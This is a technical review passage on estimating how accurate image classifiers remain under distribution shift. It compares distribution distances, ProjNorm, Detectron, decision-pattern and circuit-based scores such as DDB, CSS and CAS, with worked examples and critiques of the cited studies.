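If the covariances are equal, the formula gives the distance between the two means. It can't detect a change that doesn't affect the means or covariances. It also needs a lot of data, because the covariance matrix of a 2,048-dimensional representation has about 2.1 million separate entries, and sampling noise in them inflates the distance.

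As with the nuclear norm, converting either distance into an accuracy estimate requires datasets on which the model's accuracy is known. Deng and Zheng's AutoEval (2021) does this with the Fréchet distance.

### Mahalanobis distance for a single input

A clinician may want to know about one photograph instead of a thousand. The Mahalanobis distance compares its representation h(x) with the average representation μ_c of each class c in the source data:

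M(x) = the smallest value over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

All classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which describes the variation within them. Multiplying by its inverse scales distance by the normal variation in each direction. A difference of two units contributes 0.25 to M(x) along a direction with a standard deviation of 4, but 16 along one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Lee, Lee, Lee and Shin proposed this detector in 2018 to find unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated inputs.

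*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that checking inputs one at a time can miss a shift in the population. When the proportions of the two groups from the first section change, accuracy falls, but every new input still belongs to a familiar group. A two-sample test on the whole batch would detect the change if the model represents the two groups differently.

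### Equal distances, unequal damage

Suppose a representation has two coordinates and the classifier uses only the first. It predicts "plus" if that coordinate is above 0 and "minus" otherwise. The plus and minus classes are equally common, with means of +1 and −1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second. Each class is normally distributed with a variance of 1 on both coordinates. Accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

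Moving every point by 1 along the axis the classifier does not use changes none of its predictions, so accuracy stays the same. If every point instead moves by +1 along the axis it does use, the class means become 2 and 0. The classifier is then right on Φ(2) = 97.7% of the plus class but only half of the minus class, so its accuracy is 73.9%.

| | Source | Moved along the unread axis | Moved along the read axis |
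|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| Fréchet distance from the source | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MMD² from the source, with b = 1 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.044 |
| Average confidence, if calibrated on the source | 84% | 84% | 86% |

The Fréchet distance is the same for both moves, and MMD is larger for the harmless one. This is because the points are more spread out along the read axis, so a step of 1 leaves more overlap there. Confidence doesn't identify the harmful move either, because that move pushes more points away from the boundary than towards it. A shift can also raise accuracy, to 97.7% if each class moves one unit away from the other along the read axis, and the Fréchet distance is then 0.82.

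A new camera that caused the harmful move would change p(y|z) but not p(y|x). Before the move, a point at 0 on the read axis was equally likely to belong to either class. Afterwards, it has an 88% chance of being a minus. No distance between the unlabelled clouds can detect this change, because it depends on where each class moved.

Real networks have many directions in their representations that don't affect the output, including at least 1,048 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50's. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 on many corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Two of the copies had nearly the same Fréchet distance from the source data (223.4 and 224.0), but accuracy was 61.1% on one and 47.0% on the other. For another pair with nearly equal MMD, accuracy was 66.5% and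 47.7%.

Fréchet distance still tracked error closely in these tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 over all the corrupted copies and three networks. That is probably because each corruption comes in five strengths, and a stronger one both moves the activations further and causes more errors. Natural shifts don't come in graded strengths like this. In 2025, Deng and colleagues still described the relation between distribution distance and accuracy as often inconsistent.

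### Retraining on the model's own answers

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, compare weights instead of activations. Their score, ProjNorm, takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on m target inputs and treat its answers as labels.
2. Take the pretrained network from which developers made the classifier, and fine-tune a fresh copy on the target inputs with those labels.
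3. Fine-tune another fresh copy on m labelled source examples, using the same procedure.
4. Compute ‖θₛ − θₜ‖, the Euclidean distance between the two copies' weights. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

A linear model shows how this can reveal errors that the outputs miss. If the training inputs vary in only some directions, the simplest model that fits them gives every other direction a weight of zero. If the target inputs also vary in those other directions, and the right answer depends on them, the model's error grows but its outputs don't change, so its confidence stays flat. A second model trained to reproduce those outputs on the target inputs ends up with different weights, because its inputs contain the new directions. Yu, Yang and colleagues simulated this case and found that the linear version of ProjNorm, which measures the change in weights, rose with the error.

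On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ProjNorm had an average R² of 0.972, compared with 0.939 for ATC. On language datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.603 and 0.522. ProjNorm's residuals were only weakly correlated with those of the other methods (between −0.19 and 0.05), while the other methods' residuals all had correlations of at least 0.65 with one another. An internal measurement needs to provide this kind of independent information, but averaging ProjNorm with ATC raised R² only from 0.978 to 0.982 because there was little left to explain.

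ProjNorm needs a lot of target inputs. On CIFAR-100, its R² was 0.972 with 5,000 images, 0.942 with 1,000 and 0.466 with 100. It also tends to predict too much error under label shift, because it responds to every difference between the distributions, including ones that make the task easier. On images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, it predicted an error of 28% when the true error was 100%. (The rival methods predicted less than 0%.)

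### How far apart the predicted classes lie

Xie and colleagues replaced distance from the source with a score that uses only the target. They group the target inputs by predicted class, compute the average representation μⱼ of each group and the overall average μ, and calculate

S = log[ Σⱼ mⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

where mⱼ is the number of inputs in group j and k is the number of classes. This is the dispersion score that ODP-Bench tested. Because the group sizes add up to the sample size, doubling the sample raises S by log 2, so only datasets of equal size are comparable.

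The score gets the two-axis example right. The average squared distance from the group centres to the overall centre is 1.36 both in the source and after the harmless move, and falls to 1.12 after the harmful one. The score fails for the network that recognises birds only by their background, because that network's representations have the same distribution on source and target.

In their 2023 tests, Xie and colleagues followed single networks across corrupted datasets. The table gives the average R² over three networks.

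| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.727 |
| ATC | 0.926 | 0.946 | 0.693 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| ProjNorm | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Dispersion score | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

In these averages, the dispersion score beat ProjNorm on CIFAR-10, but ProjNorm was ahead on CIFAR-100 and slightly ahead on TinyImageNet, although the paper presents the dispersion score as the better method. In a separate test with very unequal class sizes, the dispersion score was ahead on CIFAR-100 too. It is also much faster, taking about 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 dataset against 326 for ProjNorm, and it still worked well with 50 images. How tightly each group clusters around its own centre was largely unrelated to the error.

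These results did not carry over to ODP-Bench in 2025, where the score's rank correlation averaged only 0.47. ODP-Bench has harder shifts and a different task, ranking many networks on one dataset. Networks differ in the scale of their activations, and doubling every activation while halving the output weights would raise S by log 4 without changing any predictions. Following one network over time avoids that problem. ODP-Bench did not include Fréchet distance, MMD or ProjNorm, so the evidence that ProjNorm predicts accuracy still comes mostly from corrupted images.

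### Training classifiers to disagree

A test for harmful shift should ignore changes that don't affect predictions. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced the Detectron, which attempts this by training classifiers to agree with the deployed model on source data and disagree with it on a small set of new inputs, much like the critics in Dis². If the source data determines the right answers for those inputs, disagreeing on them should be difficult.

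Some disagreement is always possible, so the count needs a baseline. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, sets it as follows:

1. Take m source inputs that the model has never seen and train an ensemble of five classifiers to disagree on them. Count the inputs on which they succeed.
2. Repeat this 100 times with different inputs and random seeds, and choose a threshold τ so that 95% of the runs have fewer than τ disagreements.
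3. Train an ensemble in exactly the same way on m target inputs, and raise an alarm if it disagrees on more than τ of them.

The Detectron is designed to have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. With only 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, it raised the alarm in 83% of runs. A second version of the test compares the entropy of the ensemble's predictions instead of counting disagreements. This version beat all the baselines on heart disease records. The variables looked similar in both sets of hospitals, but a network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

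The result depends on how long the classifiers train and how flexible they are. If they train for too long, they disagree with the model on nearly everything in both the source and target samples, and the test becomes useless. In Ginsberg's experiments with 100 images, the gap between the two samples was largest after about 50 training batches, although 10 were enough for the test to work. A very flexible classifier can disagree with the model even on data close to the source, while a rigid one may miss a real shift.

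Ginsberg's example of a harmless shift is a set of handwritten digits with blacked-out corners, on which a simple network stays nearly 100% accurate. But a large enough harmless shift could still trigger the alarm. In the two-axis example, suppose every point moves by 10 along the unread axis. A linear classifier that subtracts 0.2 times the unread coordinate from the read one agrees with the original classifier on about 96% of source points but disagrees on about 42% of target points, even though the original's accuracy is still 84%. Disagreement shows that the source data didn't determine the answer on those target points, and the deployed model may still be right.

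### Weighting activations by their effect on the output

Another way to discount unread directions is to multiply each activation by its influence on the answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, did this in May 2026 for convolutional networks, in which each channel is a map of one feature's activity across the image. For class c and channel k, they compute

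pₖ = wₖ · aₖ

where aₖ is the channel's average activation and wₖ is the average gradient of the class's output score with respect to that channel. The vector p is the image's decision pattern. Decision Pattern Shift (DPS) is the angle-based distance from the average pattern p̄ of training images in the same class:

DPS(x) = 1 − cos(p(x), p̄)

In the two-axis example, the output doesn't depend on one of the coordinates, so the gradient for that coordinate is zero and moving along it leaves DPS unchanged. Decision patterns were more consistent within classes than activations were. For ResNets on CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between the decision patterns of two images of the same class was 0.925, compared with 0.810 for their activations.

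Deng, Li and colleagues compared DPS with the generalization gap, meaning an image's loss minus the average training loss of its class. Across CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the correlation for single images was at least 0.78. It was 0.930 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and fell to 0.855 when 20% of the training labels were wrong.

The class c in the formula is the image's true class, so these numbers don't show that DPS can estimate accuracy without labels. If an engineer used the predicted class instead, a thrush over water that the network misclassifies as a gull could have a typical gull pattern and a DPS near zero. Some correlation between DPS and the loss also follows from the definitions, because the entries of p add up to roughly the true class's output score, and the loss depends on that score.

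The correlations also come from ordinary test images. For shifted data, the paper shows how the distribution of DPS changes. With a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the values rose steadily from snow to blur to reduced contrast, as accuracy fell by about 25, 50 and 70%. They barely changed on STL-10, a separate set of similar images, where performance dropped by less than 20%. On coloured digits whose colour no longer matched the label, the values split into several peaks. Deng, Li and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned a different pattern for each colour.

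Plain activation distance correlated with the gap about as well as DPS did overall. The two measures differed on the correct predictions. In one comparison, nearly 40% of these had a large activation shift but a small DPS, which is good evidence that much of the movement in a real network is harmless. Once a hospital has some labelled target images, DPS could help show which channels cause the errors.

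### Which layer to measure

All these distances require choosing a layer. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million weights, using 11 labelled datasets. On data resembling the pretraining images, probes did best near the end of the network. On corrupted images and other unfamiliar data, probes on the last layers did worse than those on intermediate layers. After the transformer was fine-tuned on a dataset, its last layer worked best for that dataset.

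The position inside a layer also mattered. Each transformer layer has a feedforward part that expands every vector to four times as many dimensions, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result. On images with speckle noise, the best probe on the expanded activations reached 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for the layer's final output. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the expanded activations did worse, at 85.3% compared with 92.1%.

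Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a much larger follow-up whose results partly contradict the earlier study's. They recommend the expanded activations of the final layer, which beat that layer's output in 64% of cases, with average gains between 0.4 and 2.3 points for the mid-sized model in each of four families. The follow-up averaged the vectors of all image patches, while the earlier study used a single summary vector, which may explain part of the difference. For nine language models, the best place was around 60% of the way through the network.

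In most of these experiments, the probes were trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, so "shift" meant a difference from the pretraining data. One experiment in the follow-up is closer to the hospital's problem, because its probes were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and then classified corrupted ones. The best layer for probing was earlier when the corruption was stronger. But this result shows only which layers retain useful information, and neither study tested at which layer MMD or Fréchet distance best predicts a finished classifier's accuracy.

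A classifier computes its predictions from its last hidden layer, so that layer is the natural place to look for harmful shifts. Testing earlier layers as well raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests brings that chance back to at most 5%.

### Predicting single errors from the layers' answers

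A classifier's intermediate layers can also help predict whether a particular answer is wrong. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) attaches a linear classifier to each layer of a large vision transformer, so that each layer produces its own class scores. It records the last few layers' scores for the network's final answer and its strongest competitors, along with measures of stability, such as how often the leading class changes from layer to layer and how early the network settles on its answer. A linear model is then trained on these features, using labelled examples, to predict errors.

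They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores the error rate.

| Error detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.324 | 0.106 | 0.495 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| Best method using only outputs | 0.610 | 0.420 | 0.728 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

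LogitDynamics did slightly better than the outputs on two of the three datasets. The Mahalanobis detector was the weakest method, even though it used scores from several layers and a trained classifier to combine them. The network often gets unusual inputs right.

Beigelman and Freiman also trained each error detector on one dataset and used it on the others. LogitDynamics's performance dropped the least in this transfer. The stability measures lowered its score by 0.011 on average when the dataset stayed the same and raised it by 0.016 when the dataset changed. But moving from everyday objects to types of scenery changes the task, including the classes. Beigelman and Freiman did not test the same task with corrupted images or a new camera, and they leave other distribution shifts to future work. A hospital could estimate the error rate on its new photographs by averaging the predicted error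 probabilities, but only if those probabilities are still calibrated on the new photographs.

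## Comparing circuits in image classifiers

An activation can change a lot without changing a network's answer if nothing later in the network uses it. A circuit should contain only the components and connections that affect the answer, so a change in a circuit may be a better warning than a change in the activations as a whole. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried to use the circuits of image classifiers to predict how accurate the classifiers would be on new data.

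### Extracting a circuit edge by edge

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later components read. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can change what one component passes to another and leave everything else alone. The researcher can then draw the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feedforward blocks and the output scores, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output.

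ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 11,611 edges if each head counts as a separate receiver. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, give all the heads in a layer one shared input node, which leaves 2,041 edges. Their method then finds the circuit for a class, such as zebras, in five steps:

1. Collect images that the network correctly classifies as zebras. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the zebra and filling the gap with plausible background.
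2. Run the network on both versions and store every component's output.
3. Ablate one edge, by giving the receiving component the sender's output from the corrupted image instead of the clean one.
4. Measure how far the zebra score falls relative to the competing classes. If the fall is small, remove the edge permanently. Repeat for the next edge.
5. Check that the network is still accurate when only the remaining edges carry information from the clean image.

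The input to a component v during this process is

in_v = Σᵤ [ i_uv · rᵤ(x) + (1 − i_uv) · rᵤ(x̃) ]

where rᵤ is the output of component u, x is the clean image, x̃ is the corrupted one, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is still in the circuit and 0 otherwise. An edge's importance is the change in the output when its i_uv goes from 1 to 0.

The choice of corrupted image determines what the circuit can contain. For the network that recognises gulls by the water behind them, cutting the gull out of the image leaves the water in place. The network's answer therefore stays the same whichever edge the researcher ablates, and the method finds no circuit. An edge's average output over many images is a better replacement for finding shortcuts in the background.

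### Gradient approximations

Testing thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate their importance from gradients. If an edge carries the value a on the clean image and a′ is its replacement, the change in the output L is approximately

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradients from one backward pass to estimate how much ablating each edge would change the output. The estimate can be very inaccurate when the output isn't close to linear. Suppose the output is the smaller of a and 1, and an edge carries a = 2. Ablating the edge sets a to 0 and lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge no importance. A variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the original and ablated values. Here, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1,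 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimated change is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, much closer to the true change of 1.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, derive two predictors of accuracy from the circuits of vision transformers. The supplement to *Inside-Out* compares extraction methods by their faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the output of the whole network:

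f(C) = 1 − KL(y ‖ y_C) / KL(y ‖ y_∅)

y is the full network's output, y_C is the output with everything outside the circuit ablated, and y_∅ is the output with every edge ablated. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions. (The printed formula has a 1 in the denominator, apparently a misprint for 0, the full network's divergence from itself.) The table gives the average of |1 − f| over circuits of all sizes, so lower is better.

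| Extraction method | Coloured digits, small transformer | Coloured digits, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Ablating edges directly | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On the larger networks, the gradient methods are about as faithful as direct ablation, so the approximation loses little. But all three are much less faithful than uniform gradient sampling on ImageNet, and EAP-IG does slightly worse than random edges on the small transformer. Two methods can therefore give quite different circuits for the same network and data.

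The same method can also find different circuits when it runs on different images of the same class. *Certified Circuits* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits on ImageNet and several shifted datasets by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 30 components each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/40 = 0.5. Leaving out components whose membership in the circuit was unstable gave higher and more consistent overlap than ordinary extraction, except on ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where overlap varied widely under both methods. Stable circuits are easier to compare, but the omitted components may be the ones that respond to a shift, so an engineer looking for warnings may still want to examine them.

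### Ranking networks by the depth of their circuits

The first of the two predictors, Dependency Depth Bias (DDB), is for choosing among several networks before deployment. It requires target inputs but no labels. DDB is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a network's reliance on deep connections to its reliance on shallow ones. The score is 0 if the network relies equally on both, and about 1.1 if it relies three times as much on deep connections. A higher score predicts higher target accuracy. One plausible reason is that early layers respond more to edges and textures, which change with style or camera, while later layers respond more to whole objects.

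PACS, the main test detailed below, contains seven object classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Training on one style and testing on another gives 12 tasks. The table shows the average and the lowest of the rank correlations that *Inside-Out* reports for these tasks. The suffixes are the paper's names for three versions of DDB.

| Score | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
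|---|---|---|
| DDB-out | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DDB-global | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| DDB-deep | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Source accuracy | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Average confidence | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Effective rank of the representation | 0.39 | −0.45 |

Peng and colleagues claim an average improvement of 13.4% over existing predictors across their tasks. On PACS, however, DDB-out is only about 2% better than source accuracy as a predictor. It ranked the networks better than source accuracy did on 10 of the 12 tasks, mostly by small margins. Its linear fit to target accuracy was clearly better, with an average R² of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for source accuracy.

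Source accuracy does so well here partly because the pool contains some very weak networks. The networks trained from scratch averaged 48% accuracy on the source style and 20% on the other styles, where guessing among the seven classes would give 14%. Four of the five pretrained groups averaged between 66% and 70% on the other styles. Almost any sensible score can separate those four groups from the networks trained from scratch.

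Choosing among the good networks is harder. Networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet had the highest source accuracy (96.6%), but those based on OpenAI's CLIP did better on the target styles (69.5% against 67.7%) despite a lower source accuracy (92.1%). The correlations over the whole pool don't show whether DDB can be used to choose correctly between good networks, which is the choice a buyer would face.

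### Tracking one network with the Circuit Shift Score

The second predictor, the Circuit Shift Score (CSS), is for a network already in use. An engineer extracts one circuit from source data and another from unlabelled target data and measures the distance between them. *Inside-Out* defines several versions. Some compare vectors e₁ and e₂ that contain the importance of every edge:

cosine distance = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

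Euclidean distance = ‖e₁ − e₂‖

Another vector version takes the rank correlation between e₁ and e₂. The graph versions include the Jaccard distance, which keeps only the most important edges of each circuit and compares the two sets:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two other versions compare the overall shape of the graph, one using the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix and the other using a signature derived from those eigenvalues.

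Suppose a network has four edges, with importances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 on the source and 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the target. The cosine distance is 0.17, which suggests a modest change. The rank correlation is 0.2 and the Jaccard distance between the top three edges of each circuit is 0.5, and both suggest a large change. The measures' scales aren't comparable, so an engineer has to learn from other shifts what counts as a large value for each, which is also necessary for setting an alarm.

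Peng and colleagues report that CSS correlates with accuracy 34.1% better than existing predictors do on average. Their tests used four datasets:

- PACS, with sketches as the source and nine target sets.
- Camelyon17, with 34 tissue slides as separate target sets. Most came from new hospitals.
- FMoW, with satellite images from five regions in each of two later periods.
- ImageNet, with 27 target sets, of which 25 are five kinds of corruption at five strengths.

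The nine PACS sets provide less evidence than nine independent sets would, because they are random thirds of only three styles. If the network's accuracies on the three styles don't overlap, a score that orders the styles correctly but ranks the sets within each style at random would still have an average rank correlation of 0.9. A score has a one in six chance of ordering three styles correctly by luck. The hospital slides are a harder test and more relevant to a clinic.

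Like all label-free measurements, CSS can't detect a pure change in p(y|x). It would also miss the failure of the network that recognises birds only by their background. Water appears equally often in the source and target photographs, so the average importance of each edge stays the same.

### The Circuit Alignment Score

DDB and CSS both need target images. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) for cases where there are none. CAS requires several source domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. If a network recognises dogs through the same kind of circuit in all of these, it may also recognise them in paintings.

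CAS can use any method that extracts a circuit for each class. The one that Banerjee and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Freeze a pretrained network and insert small trainable modules, called adapters, usually at three late layers. Train the adapters and a new output layer on the source domains.
2. For each class and domain, set one adapter unit at a time to zero and measure the average fall in the class's score over labelled images of that class. Keep the K units with the largest effects at each layer. In transformers, do the same for attention heads.
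3. Ablate each of these units again and measure the change in the selected units at the next adapter layer. Draw an edge wherever the change exceeds a threshold.
4. Compare the resulting graphs with a graph kernel, a measure of similarity between graphs. The default is the treelet kernel, which counts the small tree-shaped patterns that two graphs have in common. It is scaled so that a graph has a similarity of 1 with itself.

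For two domains and c classes, this gives a table S, where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in the first domain and the circuit for class j in the second. The score is the average similarity within classes minus the average similarity between them:

CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − [1/(c(c − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} Sᵢⱼ

Suppose there are three classes and the similarities are as follows.

| | Guitar, sketches | Dog, sketches | Horse, sketches |
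|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar, photographs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog, photographs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Horse, photographs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The diagonal entries average (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.7, and the six other entries average 1.6/6 = 0.267, so CAS is 0.7 − 0.267 = 0.433. The horse circuit for photographs is more similar to the dog circuit for sketches (0.6) than to the horse circuit for sketches (0.4), so the network may confuse the two animals when the style changes.

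A network's overall score is the average over all pairs of source domains. Banerjee and colleagues describe the kernels as using each unit's importance and each edge's weight, but not the units' identities. Two circuits with the same shape could therefore score as similar even if they share no units, whereas the Jaccard version of CSS would give them the maximum distance.

### Why compare circuits instead of activations

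Researchers already had several ways to compare representations. Banerjee and colleagues test three of them as predictors of target accuracy:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether two representations treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. If X and Y are matrices with one row per input and every column averaging zero, linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
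- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each representation to the directions that hold 99% of its variance, then measures how strongly the best-matched directions correlate.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation and correlates the two tables.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can distinguish two networks that produce the same final representation through different computations, even though one computation may fail on unfamiliar inputs while the other keeps working. The argument is sound for measures that use only the last layer on source data. But the two computations would usually produce different activations at earlier layers, so an engineer could detect the difference by comparing those activations, without extracting any circuits.

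The experiments may also put these three measures at a disadvantage. The measures were designed to compare two representations of the same inputs, so row 12 of X and row 12 of Y should come from the same image. A photograph of a dog has no corresponding sketch, and the paper's description of the baselines doesn't explain how the images were paired. According to the main text, the measures compared embeddings of the circuit graphs, but according to the appendix, they compared activations from the last hidden layer. If the main text is right, the theorem about activations can't explain the poor results.

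### Results for 48 networks

The test pool has 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. One method is ordinary training (ERM), and the other three (IRM, CORAL and DANN) encourage a network to treat all domains alike. Each network learned from all domains except one, which served as the target. Besides PACS, Banerjee and colleagues used Office-Home, which has four domains and 65 classes of everyday objects, and DomainNet, which has six domains and 345 classes. The table gives the average rank correlation with target accuracy.

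| Score | Data needed | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Labelled source domains | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Source accuracy | Labelled source | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Target inputs, several models | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ProjNorm | Target inputs | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| ATC | Target inputs | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CKA | Source | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
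| MMD | Target inputs | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| SVCCA | Source | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | Source | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| CAS, vision transformers | Labelled source domains | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| DDB, vision transformers | Target inputs | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| CSS, vision transformers | Target inputs | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

(ATC and CKA match to two decimal places on all three benchmarks, which is odd for methods with so little in common.)

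If these figures are right, CAS adds a lot of information beyond source accuracy. On PACS, source accuracy alone explains 0.73² = 53% of the variance in the networks' ranks, and CAS alone explains 0.88² = 77%. Together they must explain at least 77%, so CAS explains at least half of the variance that source accuracy doesn't. These percentages are approximate because the correlations are averages over several targets.

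The gain in practice may be smaller. With cartoons as the target, someone testing networks in order of CAS would find the best one within the first five, compared with seven for source accuracy and 18 for ATC.

CSS has a higher correlation (0.98) than CAS on PACS, and Banerjee and colleagues respond that CSS uses data from the deployment setting while CAS doesn't. The distinction is fair, but the two correlations may not measure the same thing. The original tests applied CSS to one network across several target sets, whereas CAS ranks many networks on one target. The baseline protocols don't cover CSS, so it isn't clear which setup produced the 0.98. If it comes from the PACS test with nine target sets, it is weaker evidence than a correlation over 48 networks.

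The DomainNet result also varies within the paper. The correlations for the six separate targets average 0.76, and the correlation in the appendix on noise is 0.725 before a correction and 0.775 after it. All of these are above the 0.62 for source accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues also report significance tests with ten random permutations, which are too few to properly support a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

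### How much depends on the settings

Banerjee and colleagues set K, the number of units to keep per layer, to 30 on PACS, 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet. CAS correlated most strongly with target accuracy at these values, which nobody can identify without target labels. With K = 30, the correlation on Office-Home would have been 0.78. On DomainNet, it would have been 0.65 with K = 20 and 0.70 with K = 40. With these smaller values, CAS would still have beaten source accuracy, but by less.

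The choice of kernel matters more. With a kernel that compares random walks through the graphs, the correlations were 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64, almost the same as for source accuracy. A kernel based on optimal transport gave 0.82, 0.76 and 0.74. The paper argues that the smooth peaks in its tests of K and the other settings show that CAS isn't an artefact of one configuration. This is reasonable evidence against a fluke, but a developer with a new dataset still has to choose the settings without seeing the peak.

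Part of the correlation may also come from differences between training methods, since ordinary training tended to give low CAS and low target accuracy, while IRM gave high values of both. Banerjee and colleagues address this by holding either the training method or the architecture fixed, and still find correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Holding both fixed leaves only three networks, too few for a useful correlation. CAS is therefore better supported for choosing an architecture or training method than for choosing among near-identical networks, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50.

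Extraction noise seems to be a smaller problem. When Banerjee and colleagues extracted circuits from separate samples of the same PACS domain, the circuits differed by 0.096 on average (one minus the similarity), compared with 0.501 between domains. On DomainNet the figures were 0.142 and 0.559, so noise made up a larger share of the difference, partly because there were fewer images per class.

### The need for several source domains

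CAS needs labelled images from at least two source domains, although the paper's abstract presents it as a prediction from a model's weights alone. The images are needed because every importance score is an average over them. With only one domain, each class's circuit is compared with itself, so the diagonal of S is all ones and CAS measures only how different the classes are from one another. In that case the correlation with target accuracy was about 0.39 to 0.52, so a clinic with data from one hospital would have little reason to use CAS.

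More domains make the estimate steadier. Suppose two networks' scores differ by m on average over all possible domains, and the difference has standard deviation σ across domains. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that M randomly drawn domains put the networks in the wrong order is at most σ²/(Mm²). If m = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 4/M. It is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for the three source domains of PACS, and it falls to 5% at 80 domains. The true chance may be much lower, since Chebyshev's inequality is usually loose.

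This result concerns only the order of the networks' long-run scores. To connect it to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher average accuracy over all domains always has a higher long-run CAS. Under that assumption, scores from enough domains will rank the networks correctly by average accuracy, but this assumes most of what a developer would want to know. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the assumption for imperfect networks. They support it with the observed correlations and with an argument that a network that is perfectly accurate on every domain must have similar circuits within classes and distinct ones between them. Even if that argument holds, it guarantees only that a perfect network has a positive score, and a poor network could have one too.

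The theorem also assumes that the source domains are independent draws from the same distribution of domains as the target. This is the i.i.d. assumption again, applied to domains instead of examples. The assumption fails if all the source domains share a shortcut. Suppose doctors at three hospitals mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a network uses the ink to recognise cancer. Its cancer circuit may be almost identical at all three hospitals and quite different from its circuit for healthy skin, which would give it a high CAS. But the network will fail at a fourth hospital where nobody marks the lesions.

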